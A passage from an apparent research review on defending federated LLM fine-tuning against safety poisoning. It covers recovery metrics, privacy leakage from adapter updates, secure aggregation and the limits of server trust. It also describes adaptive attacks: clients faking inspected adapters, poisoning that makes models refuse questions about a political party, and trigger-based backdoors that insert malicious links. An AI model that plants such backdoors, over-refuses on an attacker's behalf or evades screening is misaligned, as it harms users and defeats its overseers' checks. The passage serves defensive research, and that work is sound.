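Older federated systems have the same problem. *FedVal* (2023) notes that a server can't know how many clients are malicious, so a rule that removes a fixed number must remove more than is probably necessary. Clients with unusual data may then never take part. Security factors avoid the fixed number, but they can still confuse unusual clients with malicious ones. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes how defenses mistake disadvantaged clients for attackers, though unusual data is often valuable. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) likewise warns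 that robustness defenses "are not neutral".

With language models, the suspicion may be partly correct. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for ordinary training examples that push a model in the same direction as unsafe answers do. They removed the worst 20% of Tulu 3, a large public fine-tuning dataset, and trained Qwen 3 1.7B on the rest. The success rate of one jailbreak attack fell from 47.7% to 37%. When a language model instead picked the 20% by reading the examples for unsafe content, the rate was 47.3%, so most of the damaging examples evidently looked harmless.

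The removed examples included a disproportionate number of simple requests to write a Python function, arithmetic word problems, and records of crashed code. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive, not established. If they hold, a software company that trained on its own routine coding tasks could send updates that resemble an attacker's.

Choosing data that conflicts less with safety doesn't fully solve this. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least still left attack success rates above 52%. Those experiments fine-tuned whole models, so a small adapter might lose less safety.

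When the server lowers an honest client's weight, the shared model also loses some of that client's knowledge. Tao and colleagues' tests can't show how much, because all the honest clients in each federation drew their data from the same collection of general conversations, and MT-1 doesn't measure what any one client contributed.

A second measurement could help distinguish clients with rare data from clients with wrong labels. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPCA*, studied image classifiers, where both kinds of client have high losses and standard robust weighting reduced the influence of both. So the researchers also measured how well the model's internal features separated each client's images into groups, which requires no labels. A high loss is expected if the model can't separate the images, but suggests wrong labels if it can.

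For a language model, the server could compare how each update changes refusals with how it changes skill. An update that slightly weakens refusals but raises accuracy on public medical questions probably comes from a hospital, while one that only weakens refusals should get a much lower weight. The server could merge the hospital's update at full weight, then retrain the merged model to restore the lost refusals.

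## Do higher safety scores show that safety has been restored?

Higher safety scores are only partial evidence that safety has been restored. Defended models refuse far more of the blunt harmful requests in the usual tests than undefended ones do. The scores are much weaker evidence of how models handle disguised requests or long conversations, which researchers have hardly tested in federated models. A defended model can also match the safety score of its unattacked version and still answer nearly half of all harmful requests unsafely.

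### Restored to what?

The server could compare the defended model with the original model from before any fine-tuning. This comparison makes sense only if the original had safety training, as it did in Noh and Baek's experiment. Whether their defended model regained its original safety depends on the test. With both repair and a client-side filter, it refused slightly fewer AdvBench requests than the original, but it was better at picking the safer of two answers.

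Another baseline is the model that the same federation would have trained without attackers. Screening can at best return the server to roughly this model, because it removes the malicious clients' influence and adds nothing. Retraining can go further because it brings in new safety data. If $S$ is a safety score, the share of the lost safety that a defense recovers is

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{defended}} - S_{\text{attacked}}}{S_{\text{unattacked}} - S_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

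The table applies this to MD-Judge scores from Tao and colleagues (screening) and Ye and colleagues (retraining), with WildChat as the honest data and BeaverTails as the malicious data.

| Defense | Base model | Unattacked | Attacked | Defended | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow-level screening | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.85 | 7.88 | 51.35 | 95% |
| Retraining, outside model's data | Llama 2 7B | 43.27 | 12.31 | 82.12 | 225% |
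| Retraining, self-written data | Llama 2 7B | 43.27 | 12.31 | 57.69 | 147% |

The two studies used different base models and adapter sizes, so the table doesn't show that retraining beats screening by 31 points, but it does show that the defenses have different effects. A share far above 100% means that the server has made the model safer than its honest clients would have. This is welcome, but it isn't the same as restoring the safety that poisoning removed.

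A server operator who plans to release the model also needs a fixed standard, such as safe answers to 95% of harmful requests. The table shows that Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 240 of the 520 requests without an attack, so even perfect screening would leave a model that few people would call safe. With the same data, Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.00 without an attack and 95.96 after screening. Screening restored both models about equally well, but only the Qwen model would meet the 95% standard.

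Ma and colleagues report no score for an unattacked federation or for the original model. Their final Rule score of 92.54 is a large improvement over plain averaging, but without those baselines we can't tell how much of the lost safety the defense restored.

### When the measures disagree

The choice of measure can affect the result as much as the choice of baseline. The model retrained on self-written data recovered 147% of its lost safety by MD-Judge (see the table above), but only 32% by the Rule score.

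An answer can contain a refusal phrase and still be harmful. In Tao and colleagues' tests with WildChat, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.81 on Rule and 53.85 on MD-Judge without any attack. So at least 161 of its 520 answers must have contained a refusal phrase even though MD-Judge classified them as unsafe. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two scores differed by only 12 answers.

MD-Judge can also classify an answer as safe when it contains no refusal phrase, as it did for at least 36 answers after Ye and colleagues retrained their LMSYS-Chat model on the outside model's data.

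The result also depends on the test questions, so a better judge alone doesn't settle the matter. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics and used the same judge to score its answers to two sets of harmful requests. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on one set, but more often on the other.

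Some models also became incoherent after training on multiple-choice questions, and often answered harmful requests with a single letter. The judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a single letter gives no harmful help. A defense that made such a model coherent again could therefore raise its safety score without making it safer.

### Safer, or just less capable?

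Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should first decide what the fine-tuned model has to be good at, and compare safety only among models that are good at it. Otherwise a defense can get a high safety score by undoing the fine-tuning.

They tested this on Safe LoRA, which projects suspicious parts of an adapter onto a safety subspace. They fine-tuned four models on harmless data, using four adapter settings and saving a version after each of five passes. They then measured accuracy on the task and the percentage of harmful answers to 1,840 unsafe prompts. The table compares the most accurate ordinary version with two choices of Safe LoRA version. Each cell gives accuracy, then harmful answers, both in percent.

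| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA, safest | Safe LoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 68.5, 6.9 | 49.7, 2.5 | 67.8, 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 74.1, 3.6 | 67.7, 3.3 | 69.9, 6.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 72.8, 8.5 | 78.1, 6.6 | 79.1, 6.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, science | 77.7, 5.7 | 67.8, 6.6 | 75.9, 9.7 |

In the first row, the safest version is 18 points less accurate than the most accurate one and reduces harmful answers by only 0.7 points. Reporting safety alone would make the wrong version look better. Safe LoRA improved both accuracy and safety in the third row but made both worse in the last.

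The second row is an exception to the claim in the paper's text that Safe LoRA improves safety on both Llama models. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the share of harmful answers from 5.1% to 3.6%, and the most accurate Safe LoRA version raised it to 6.7%. The "safest" column also overstates safety, since it picks the lowest of about 20 harmfulness scores, some of which will be low by luck.

All this fine-tuning data was harmless, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well Safe LoRA removes poison. The lesson for a federated server is to set a minimum accuracy on the clients' tasks, discard every repaired model that falls short, and choose the safest of the rest. The MT-1 score is too general to replace that task test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, to catch models that have started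 to produce nonsense.

### What the federated tests leave out

| Study | Safety test | Helpfulness or skill test | Refusal of harmless requests | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | AdvBench | MT-1, programming | Not measured | 7B |
| Noh and Baek | AdvBench, HHH | MT-Bench | Not measured | 8B |
| Tao and colleagues | AdvBench | MT-1 | Not measured | 8B |
| Ma and colleagues | Harmful requests from public datasets | None | Not measured | 8B |

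A model that refused everything would get a perfect Rule score. MT-1 would detect a failure that extreme, but it could easily miss needless refusals of questions that only sound dangerous. Retraining carries the greatest risk of these refusals, since as few as ten safety examples caused many of them in Xie and colleagues' tests. A server could check for them with little effort using XSTest's 250 harmless prompts.

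Attackers can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, their targets included lawyers and gamers, and refusals rose with the share of malicious clients. A test with only harmful requests wouldn't reveal this.

AdvBench is also a narrower test than it appears, because many of its 520 requests are similar. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45% of them are nearly identical to another request in the set. At a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school math problems. If the 520 requests carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the standard error of a score near 50% would be 5 percentage points instead of 2.2.

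The requests rely heavily on blatant wording, such as "steal" or "without getting caught", and the harmful questions in Ye and colleagues' defense data are similarly direct. The retrained model may therefore have partly learned to refuse sinister wording. Models with ordinary safety training have this weakness too. When Golchin and Wetter removed the blatant language from AdvBench requests but kept their intent, the average rate of harmful answers across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%.

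Noh and Baek's result is somewhat reassuring on this point. Their repair data was unrelated to AdvBench, yet the repaired model refused nearly all of AdvBench's requests. But the model had learned to refuse such requests before federated fine-tuning began, so the repair may only have restored that behavior.

None of the four studies reports a separate score for jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests. Ma and colleagues come closest, since 7,223 of the 49,765 question-and-answer pairs in their data came from WildJailbreak, a public jailbreak dataset. Some of those requests were probably in the test, but the scores don't show how the model handled them. The studies also judge safety one answer at a time, whereas a user can begin with innocent questions and work up to a harmful one.

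The researchers also didn't try to undo their own repairs by training the finished model on harmful data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which cheap LoRA training cut the refusal rate of Llama 2 chat models from 100% to about 1%. Ordinary safety training can't withstand this, so it would be unfair to expect a repair to. But a repaired model might become unsafe after fewer harmful examples than the original would. This matters even before release if the server repairs the model every round, because malicious clients immediately resume training on the repaired model.

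The evaluations also lack repeated runs. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the same harmless data five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model complied with 73% of unsafe requests after one run and 82% after another. The same model can also give different answers to the same prompt, but according to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), benchmarks usually test each prompt only once.

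Tao and colleagues' results seem to include an accidental repeat of the same experiment. They list two unattacked WildChat federations, one beside each malicious dataset, although neither federation has a malicious client to use that data. The two federations scored 84.81 and 82.31 on Rule, and 53.85 and 52.69 on MD-Judge. With differences of this size, we can't tell whether a screened model that scored 51.35 on MD-Judge is really less safe than an unattacked one. The differences are too small to affect the main finding, since plain averaging scored 7.88.

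No model in the table has more than about 8 billion parameters. The attack probably works on larger models, since the fine-tuning experiment that Fraser and colleagues cite included one with 70 billion. It is unknown whether the defenses would work as well at that size.

### Does safety training change more than the first words?

If a repair teaches the model only to open with a refusal, which researchers call shallow alignment, anything that gets the model past that opening could bring the harmful answer back.

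*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model trained on refusals learns mostly from their opening words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. When it trains on a refusal, the push toward each correct token is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives that token. Suppose that before this training the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.02 as the first word, so the push toward it is proportional to 0.98. Once "Sorry, I can't" is in place, the model might already give the next word a probability of 0.9, which reduces that figure to 0.1.

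To check this, they measured how well two base Llama models predicted the tokens in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5, whereas their proof assumes values close to 1. At 0.5, training still pushes on a token with half the maximum strength, so it can change later tokens too, though less than the first ones.

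Other recent work suggests that how far into an answer the effect of safety training reaches depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with a version that trained the model in stages. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model learns to assess the user's intent before deciding how to respond, and the training's effect extends across the whole assessment.

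A model whose refusal is shallow may still recognise harm later in its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of harmfulness become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and doesn't show that safety training changes only style.

Ye and colleagues' repair trains the model to imitate refusals, which is one of the methods that Lyu and colleagues' analysis covers, so it could well be shallow. The Rule score is poorly suited to finding out, because refusal phrases usually come at the start of an answer. A server could instead compare the repaired and attacked models token by token, much as *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares an aligned model with its base version. For a harmful prompt $x$ and a harmful answer $y$, it would compute

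$$D_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{repaired}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{attacked}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$, and average the result over many prompts. If $D_t$ dropped to almost zero after the first few tokens, the repair would have changed little beyond the opening. The calculation needs only the two merged models and some harmful text, but none of the four federated studies reports it.

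## What must the server be allowed to see and trusted to do?

To repair the merged adapter, the server needs to see only the combined update, which every client receives anyway. To screen clients or reduce their weight, it normally has to see each client's own update, and researchers have recovered parts of private training texts from such updates. Encryption can hide the updates with little overhead, but then the usual screening methods stop working.

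Li and colleagues explicitly assume an honest server that can run defenses, and the other defenses rely on the same assumption. Clients therefore have to trust the server to keep what it sees private, apply the defense as promised, and judge well what counts as safe. For example, a hospital group's server might never look at patient data but still choose poor safety examples.

### What a client's update gives away

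Let $x_t$ be a layer's input for token $t$, and $\delta_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output for that token. The full gradient $G$ is the sum of $\delta_t x_t^\top$ over all tokens, so each of the $r$ rows of the gradient for $A$, which is $\frac{\alpha}{r}B^\top G$, is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the batch has no more than $r$ tokens, the rows will usually span all the inputs, and the server can test a guessed token by checking whether its input lies in that span. With a rank of 8 and 16 examples of 50 tokens each, there are only 8 rows for 800 inputs, so the test fails.

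*FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) partly got around this limit by searching for text that would produce the gradient the server observed. In attacks on Llama 2 7B with batches of four short sentences, the recovered text's word overlap with the real text was 96.6 out of 100 when clients trained all the weights and 55.7 when they used a federated variant of LoRA. Overlap in pairs of consecutive words fell further, from 93.1 to 36.3, so LoRA protected phrases better than single words.

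A server that already has a text, such as a leaked medical note, can try to determine whether a client trained on it. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with LoRA on Qwen2.5-14B in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*. Their attack perfectly separated texts in the batch from other texts for batches of up to 64. For batches of 1,024, it ranked a text from the batch above an outside one about 96% of the time. But their LoRA module had a width of 2,560, far above the usual ranks of 1 to 64, and each client sent a single gradient. A low-rank adapter trained for ten local steps should reveal less.

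A server that tampers with the model can learn much more. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) altered both the pretrained model and the adapter so that each column of the gradient revealed one token. With rank-4 adapters on RoBERTa-base, a small language model, they recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly. In batches of 64, they recovered 42% to 52% of the tokens.

This tampering is not designed to keep the model useful. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) note in *TIGER* that clients may detect such an attack if they can audit the model. Clients could start by comparing the frozen weights with the developer's public release. Repairing the adapter every round gives the server an excuse to change the adapter, but not the frozen model.

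Clients can add random noise to their updates, but enough noise to protect the data can ruin the model. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, another small model, noise strong enough to defeat their attack cut its accuracy from 91% to 51%. Larger batches seem to protect data with less harm to the model. According to *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), attackers extracted less personal information from LoRA and other updates as batch size grew. The step-level screening that Tao and colleagues propose increases exposure, because the server also receives part of the adapter after every local step.

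Even the finished model reveals some information about which texts it was trained on. In *LoRA-Leak* (2025), attacks on LoRA fine-tuned models ranked a training text above an unused one up to about 78% of the time under conservative training settings. Hiding the updates can't prevent this, since the clients receive the merged model.

### How secure aggregation hides the updates

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without learning any one of them. Suppose three clients want to send the numbers 4, 1 and 7. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds and the other subtracts. If clients 1 and 2 agree on 20, clients 1 and 3 on −9, and clients 2 and 3 on 15, they send

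$$4 + 20 - 9 = 15, \qquad 1 - 20 + 15 = -4, \qquad 7 + 9 - 15 = 1.$$

The server adds the masked values 15, −4 and 1 to get 12, the same total as the original values 4, 1 and 7, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. In practice, clients mask every parameter this way, drawing the masks from a range so wide that a masked value reveals nothing by itself. They also share pieces of their secrets with one another so that the others can remove a client's masks if it drops out.

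The protection is weak when few clients take part. If there are only three, any two can subtract their own updates from the total to get the third client's. In the common test setup, exactly two of the three chosen clients are malicious in 21 of the 120 possible draws, so attackers could recover an honest client's update in 17.5% of rounds. A server that controls two fake clients could do the same.

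Secure aggregation also disables most screening. *PoCQ* (2026) points out that Krum and trimmed mean need one party to see every update in the round. Weight probes and prompt tests of individual clients need this too. The server could tell each client to scale down its update by a security factor, but a malicious client would ignore the request. It could even multiply its update by ten, and the server would see only an unusual total.

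The server can still repair or test the merged adapter. But if a test fails, the server can't tell which client was responsible, so the attackers can return in the next round.

With LoRA, the server needs only sums to average $A$ and $B$ separately, but an exact merge requires the average of each client's product $BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, masking the whole product would mean sending 256 times as many numbers as masking $A$ and $B$. *Fed-SB* (2025) describes an existing alternative in which all clients share a fixed $A$ and train only $B$. The average of the $B$ matrices then gives the exact merge, and attackers can't hide harm in cross terms between clients' matrices. However, fixing $A$ limits what the adapter can learn.

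### What each defense requires

The table covers the defenses in their published or simplest form.

| Defense | What the server must see | Works under secure aggregation? | Data and models needed | Who bears the computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client-side data filter | Nothing | Yes | A safety filter | Clients |
| Retraining, once or every round | Merged adapter | Yes | Safety examples, often from an outside model | Server |
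| Projecting or shrinking the adapter (Safe LoRA, CSULoRA) | Merged adapter | Yes | An aligned model and an unaligned version | Server, very little |
| Adding a safe component (SafeMERGE, LSSF) | Merged adapter | Yes | An aligned model and harmful prompts with answers | Server |
| Testing the merged adapter on prompts | Merged adapter | Yes | Harmful prompts and a judge | Server |
| Robust aggregation rules | Every update in the round | No | None, but some need the number of attackers | Server, little |
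| Client-level weight probe | Each client's final update | No | Labelled honest and harmful training data | Server |
| Step-level weight probe | Part of the adapter after each local step | No | The same | Server, plus extra uploads by clients |
| Shadow-level weight probe | A second adapter from each client | No | The same | Mostly clients |
| Safe-FCL | Each client's update | No | New labelled data for every task | Server |
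| Testing each client's model on prompts | Each client's update | No | Harmful prompts and a judge | Server |

Sending a client's shadow adapter unmasked would reveal much of what the masks protect, even though the server never merges it, because the client trains that adapter on the same private data.

### Can the server check updates without reading them?

Hiding adapters from the server and adding them together takes little computing time. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) used homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Combining three LoRA updates for Llama 3.2 3B, each with 24.8 million parameters, took 11.33 seconds per round, or about 19 minutes over 100 rounds. This measurement suggests that such methods are practical for federated language models, at least for simple addition and a few clients, although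 Deng and colleagues dismiss them as impractical.

*FedShield-LLM* (2025) removes some of the adapters' parameters and encrypts the rest, while *SHE-LoRA* (2025) encrypts only a selected subset of the parameters. Neither technique makes a poisoned update safe.

The server can regain some screening if clients attach zero-knowledge proofs to their updates. Such a proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. According to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), these proofs can show that an update is below a size limit or comes from a correctly executed training step. The size limit would stop a client from multiplying its update by ten, but a client that trains correctly on harmful examples still produces a harmful update.

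*SLVR* (2025) notes that earlier proof-based schemes support only simple checks like the size limit, and extends them by using clients' private data for validation. Doing the same for a language model would mean running a model with billions of parameters on test prompts inside the cryptographic protocol, which is likely to be far too slow.

Tao and colleagues' weight probe looks much more practical. It flags an update $x$ when its score reaches 0.8, which is the same as

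$$a^\top x \ge (\ln 4 - c)\,\|x\|.$$

The check requires computing one weighted sum and one length, then making one comparison. A client could in principle prove that its hidden update passes, though nobody appears to have built such a proof for safety poisoning. If the client needs the probe's weights to write the proof, it can also use them to design an update that passes.

The server could also unmask sums over small groups of clients and screen those sums. This works only if attackers are rare. With 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, a random group of five would be entirely honest only 15% of the time, so dropping every group with a malicious client would discard most of the honest clients' training.

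Trusted hardware could run any of these screening methods, including prompt tests. Clients would check which program runs in a secure enclave on the server, then send their updates there. They would have to trust the hardware maker, and prompt tests would need this protection on the GPU as well. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) lists one federated scheme built on trusted hardware and several that run older aggregation rules on encrypted or divided data. Those rules would still have their weaknesses against safety poisoning.

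### Can clients check that the server screened them correctly?

A server that sees every update could quietly leave out a competitor's or replace one it dislikes. Lesaignoux and colleagues designed a system that would expose this. Each client publishes a commitment to every number in its update. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because it hides the number but prevents the client from changing it later. For a number $m$ and a random value $o$, the commitment is

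$$\mathrm{COM}(m, o) = mG + oH,$$

where $G$ and $H$ are public elements of a mathematical group. Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers, so sums are easy to verify. Sorting and clustering are much harder to prove, which rules out many robust aggregation rules.

The server therefore uses a simpler rule. It adds all the updates to get a reference, drops any whose cosine similarity to the reference is too low, and averages the rest. It then publishes a proof that it did this correctly, without revealing which clients it dropped or how many. In tests against poisoning attacks, the average loss of accuracy stayed below 4%, and making and checking the proofs took minutes.

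For language-model adapters, the commitments could take up much more space than the adapter itself. With a 3.41-million-parameter adapter, each client would need one commitment for each parameter. At 32 bytes each, a common size, the commitments would take up 109 megabytes, compared with about 7 megabytes for the adapter at 16-bit precision.

This filter relies on cosine similarity, which failed to separate honest from malicious clients in Ye and colleagues' experiment. A proof can show that the server ran the filter correctly, but not that the filter catches safety poisoning. Replacing the filter with Tao and colleagues' probe might help, since the probe also relies on sums and comparisons. The server would have to commit to the probe's weights before training so that it couldn't adjust them later to exclude a particular client.

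These proofs don't hide anything from the server, which still receives every update unencrypted. Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately left that problem aside.

Plain averaging under secure aggregation is easier to audit. The server could publish the signed, masked updates, and any client could add them up. In the example above, anyone who sees 15, −4 and 1 can confirm that the total is 12. This verifies the merge without exposing any individual update, but it doesn't protect against poisoned updates.

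### The power to realign is the power to change anything

A server that can teach the merged model to refuse bomb-making requests can use the same training to make it favour a company's products or avoid a political topic. It could also plant a backdoor by hiding poisoned examples in the safety data, though nobody has tested how many examples it would need.

A server can also do damage when its operator means well. If an outside model writes the safety data, the repaired model may inherit that model's standard for what is dangerous, which may not suit the clients' field. If the server uses a weight probe, its choice of labelled examples determines which clients' updates look suspicious.

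The simplest check is for the server to publish its safety data. Ye and colleagues' repair uses 1,000 examples, which clients can read in a few hours. They would probably notice product advertising or refusals of ordinary medical questions, but they won't reliably catch subtler problems, because even harmless-looking examples can weaken safety. Clients also can't tell from reading the data whether the server trained only on it.

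Clients could check that by repeating the repair if the server also published the pre-repair adapter, the code, the settings and the random seed. Edits like Safe LoRA are the easiest to verify, since recalculating them takes seconds and should give almost exactly the same weights. Retraining is harder to verify because rounding differs between GPUs and small differences can grow over 500 steps. Clients would have to accept some mismatch, and a dishonest server could try to hide a small change within it.

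Clients can also test the adapter before and after the repair on private prompts from their own field. A hospital would quickly notice if the model had stopped answering questions about overdoses. Malicious clients could file false complaints, so a complaint should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic reversal of the repair. These tests would also miss most backdoors.

An outside auditor could examine the safety data, the training logs and both versions of the adapter without seeing any client's update. Auditing the screening is riskier because the auditor may need to see the updates, and Deng and colleagues list a privacy auditor among the parties who could carry out their attack. No published study appears to have tested client checks or outside audits of a federated safety repair.

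Clients could instead make the final repair themselves. Each client receives the merged adapter and can edit or retrain it before use, with safety data it has chosen. Retraining would require every client to have suitable hardware, but Safe LoRA needs so little computing that even a small clinic could apply it. The repair protects only the clients that make it, so a careless client could still release the unsafe version.

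## Do the defenses hold against an attacker who plans for them?

The published tests don't show whether the defenses hold against an attacker who plans for them, because in nearly all of these tests the attackers don't try to evade the defense. In the tests by Tao and colleagues, malicious clients train on harmful answers but otherwise do what the server asks, including cooperating with its inspection. Ye and colleagues tested much the same kind of attacker, as did Li and colleagues. Ma and colleagues say they did not explore adaptive attacks or coordinated malicious clients.

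An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack around it. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* calls for fine-tuning defenses to meet the same standard. In its reproduction experiments, published conclusions repeatedly failed to carry over to other models or attack settings, so some defenses may fail even against attackers who don't adapt.

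### What each defense takes for granted

Shadow-level screening did best in Tao and colleagues' tests, but it may also be the easiest to evade. The client trains the adapter that the server inspects, and nothing ensures that this adapter corresponds to the one the server merges.

Safe-FCL, Ma and colleagues' defense, has the same weakness. It scores each client on a separate training run over the client's own data, which the server can't see. It also checks each module of the real update, but it doesn't penalize a client that scores perfectly on the separate run, so a client that faked that run could defeat both checks.

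The server could instead apply the probe to the update it is about to merge, as the client-level version does. This gives attackers less room to cheat, but the client-level version wrongly flagged up to 17% of honest updates. It also stops revising its classification of clients after round 20, so a client that behaved well early could turn malicious later without being flagged.

A fixed probe also depends on new attacks resembling its training examples. On Ma and colleagues' fifth topic, which none of the detectors had trained on, Safe-FCL's detector classified 96.6% of updates correctly, the client-level probe 91.7%, the step-level probe 90.3% and the shadow-level probe 77.2%. The attackers in this test changed the topic but didn't try to evade detection, so an attacker who did try could well do better.

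Robust aggregation rules assume that malicious updates look unusual, but *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can craft updates that resemble honest ones. Safe LoRA assumes that harmful changes lie outside a safety subspace, which anyone can compute when the aligned and base models are public. Prompt tests assume that the attacker can't predict the prompts, which is reasonable if the server writes new, varied prompts each round.

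Retraining after the last round is harder to plan around because the attackers can't respond to it, but they can still prepare for it. If the poisoned model writes its own safety data, as in Ye and colleagues' self-alignment, the attackers have already influenced the data used for the repair. Having an outside model write the data avoids that problem. Attackers could also aim for damage that survives further training, which Ye and colleagues didn't test. If the server instead repairs the model every round, the attackers receive each repaired adapter and can adjust to it.

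The more basic limit is that retraining corrects only the behavior its data covers. An attacker who knows this could choose a kind of harm the data doesn't cover.

### Poison that teaches the model to refuse

More refusal training may not help a model that attackers have taught to refuse questions it should answer. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, two of ten clients taught Llama 2 7B to refuse questions about the Democratic Party. All ten clients took part in each of the 30 rounds. The attackers poisoned their data and, in one version of the attack, also changed their training objective to emphasise the refusals.

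The table shows what percentage of questions about the party the merged model refused, and its MD-Judge score on ordinary harmful requests. Each cell gives the result for poisoned data alone, then for the altered objective.

| Server's defense | Questions about the party refused | MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95, 98 | 92.5, 90 |
| Multi-Krum | 92, 96 | 91, 89 |
| FreqFed | 94, 97 | 91, 89.5 |
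| Mesas | 93, 96 | 90, 87 |
| AlignIns | 91, 94 | 88, 85 |

No defense lowered the refusal rate on the attacker's chosen topic by more than four points. The MD-Judge safety score without an attack was 95, and helpfulness barely changed, so a server that ran only the usual tests would probably have released the model. With only one malicious client in ten, the model still refused 59% of questions on the chosen topic, averaged over four topics.

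Such refusals could do harm. In a test on one medical chatbot, poisoning 1% of the training data made the model refuse 23% of questions from patients listed as South Asian, while it seldom refused the same questions from other patients.

The paper's explanation is that refusing is a small change for a model that already knows how to refuse. Suppose the model refuses a harmless question with probability $p$, and the attacker wants to raise this to $\alpha$. The smallest possible change in its distribution of answers, measured by KL divergence, is

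$$D(\alpha\,\|\,p) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}.$$

Raising the probability of a set of answers from 2% to 90% requires a KL divergence of 3.2 nats from the original model. If the model initially gives those answers only 0.01% of the time, reaching 90% requires 8.0 nats, and more if the attacker also wants to change which answers within the set are most likely.

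The paper claims that refusal is easier whenever this extra term is above zero. That doesn't follow, because a tiny extra term can't make up for a large difference in starting probabilities. The argument works when refusals start out at least as likely as the new answers, which is probably the usual case for a chat model.

The experiments are consistent with this explanation. The refusal-trained updates lay closer to the previous round's global model than the honest updates did, while updates trained on harmful answers did not. A rule that looks for outliers would therefore be more likely to flag the honest updates than the refusal-trained ones.

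PEFTGuard, a trained classifier, also failed. The researchers added adapters poisoned in this way to its training set, using different target topics from those in the test. It still classified all ten such test adapters as clean, although it caught the adapters with other kinds of poison. Adding more examples of an attack to a probe's training data may therefore not be enough to detect that attack.

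Further training on clean data reduced the refusals but didn't eliminate them. In a test on one model, 150 passes over 1,000 examples about cricket lowered the refusal rate from around 90% to between 19% and 27%, depending on the target.

The paper doesn't test a server-side safety repair. The refusal examples in Ye and colleagues' repair don't train the model to answer political questions again, and might even make it refuse more often. The repair's ordinary examples might help if some covered the targeted topic. A server could make this more likely by adding helpful answers about political parties, ethnic groups and professions.

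The server could also test the merged model on pairs of questions that differ only in the group they mention. With no defense, the model refused 95% of questions about the target and 13% of the same questions about other topics, a gap that a few dozen pairs would reveal. The server would still have to guess which groups to include.

### When honest clients carry the poison

An attacker can poison the model without controlling a client. If organisations collect training data from users or public sources, the attacker can plant poisoned examples there, and honest clients will train on them. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 25 honest clients, each with 10% poisoned data. The poisoned examples trained the model to add a malicious link to its answer whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt.

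Every client had the same share of poisoned data, so rules that compare clients had few differences to detect. With one trigger on the WebQA question set, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time under plain averaging, 96.8% under Krum and 98.2% under FreqFed. Some rules worked well in isolated cases, such as against triggers based on writing style in another dataset, but none worked reliably.

ProtegoFed has clients clean their own data before training. Each client computes every training example's gradient for one of the adapter's last-layer $B$ matrices and applies a cosine transform to separate broad patterns from fine ones. It then sorts the examples into groups and sends the server the centre of the largest group. The server groups these centres and returns the average of the centres in the largest group. Each client sorts its data again and keeps only the examples that fall in the same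 group as that average.

This took about 13 seconds in total and found at least 92% of the poisoned examples in every main test. The attack success rate fell to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. When the data contained no poison, the filter lowered accuracy by less than one point.

The server helps most when some clients have more poisoned data than clean data. In one test, 40% of clients had mostly clean data, and two groups of 30% each had mostly poisoned data, each from a different attacker. The clients found only 11% of the poisoned examples on their own, but 99% with the server's help. That worked because the clean group was the largest. If a single attacker had poisoned all the other clients in the same way, the server would presumably have led every client to keep the poisoned examples.

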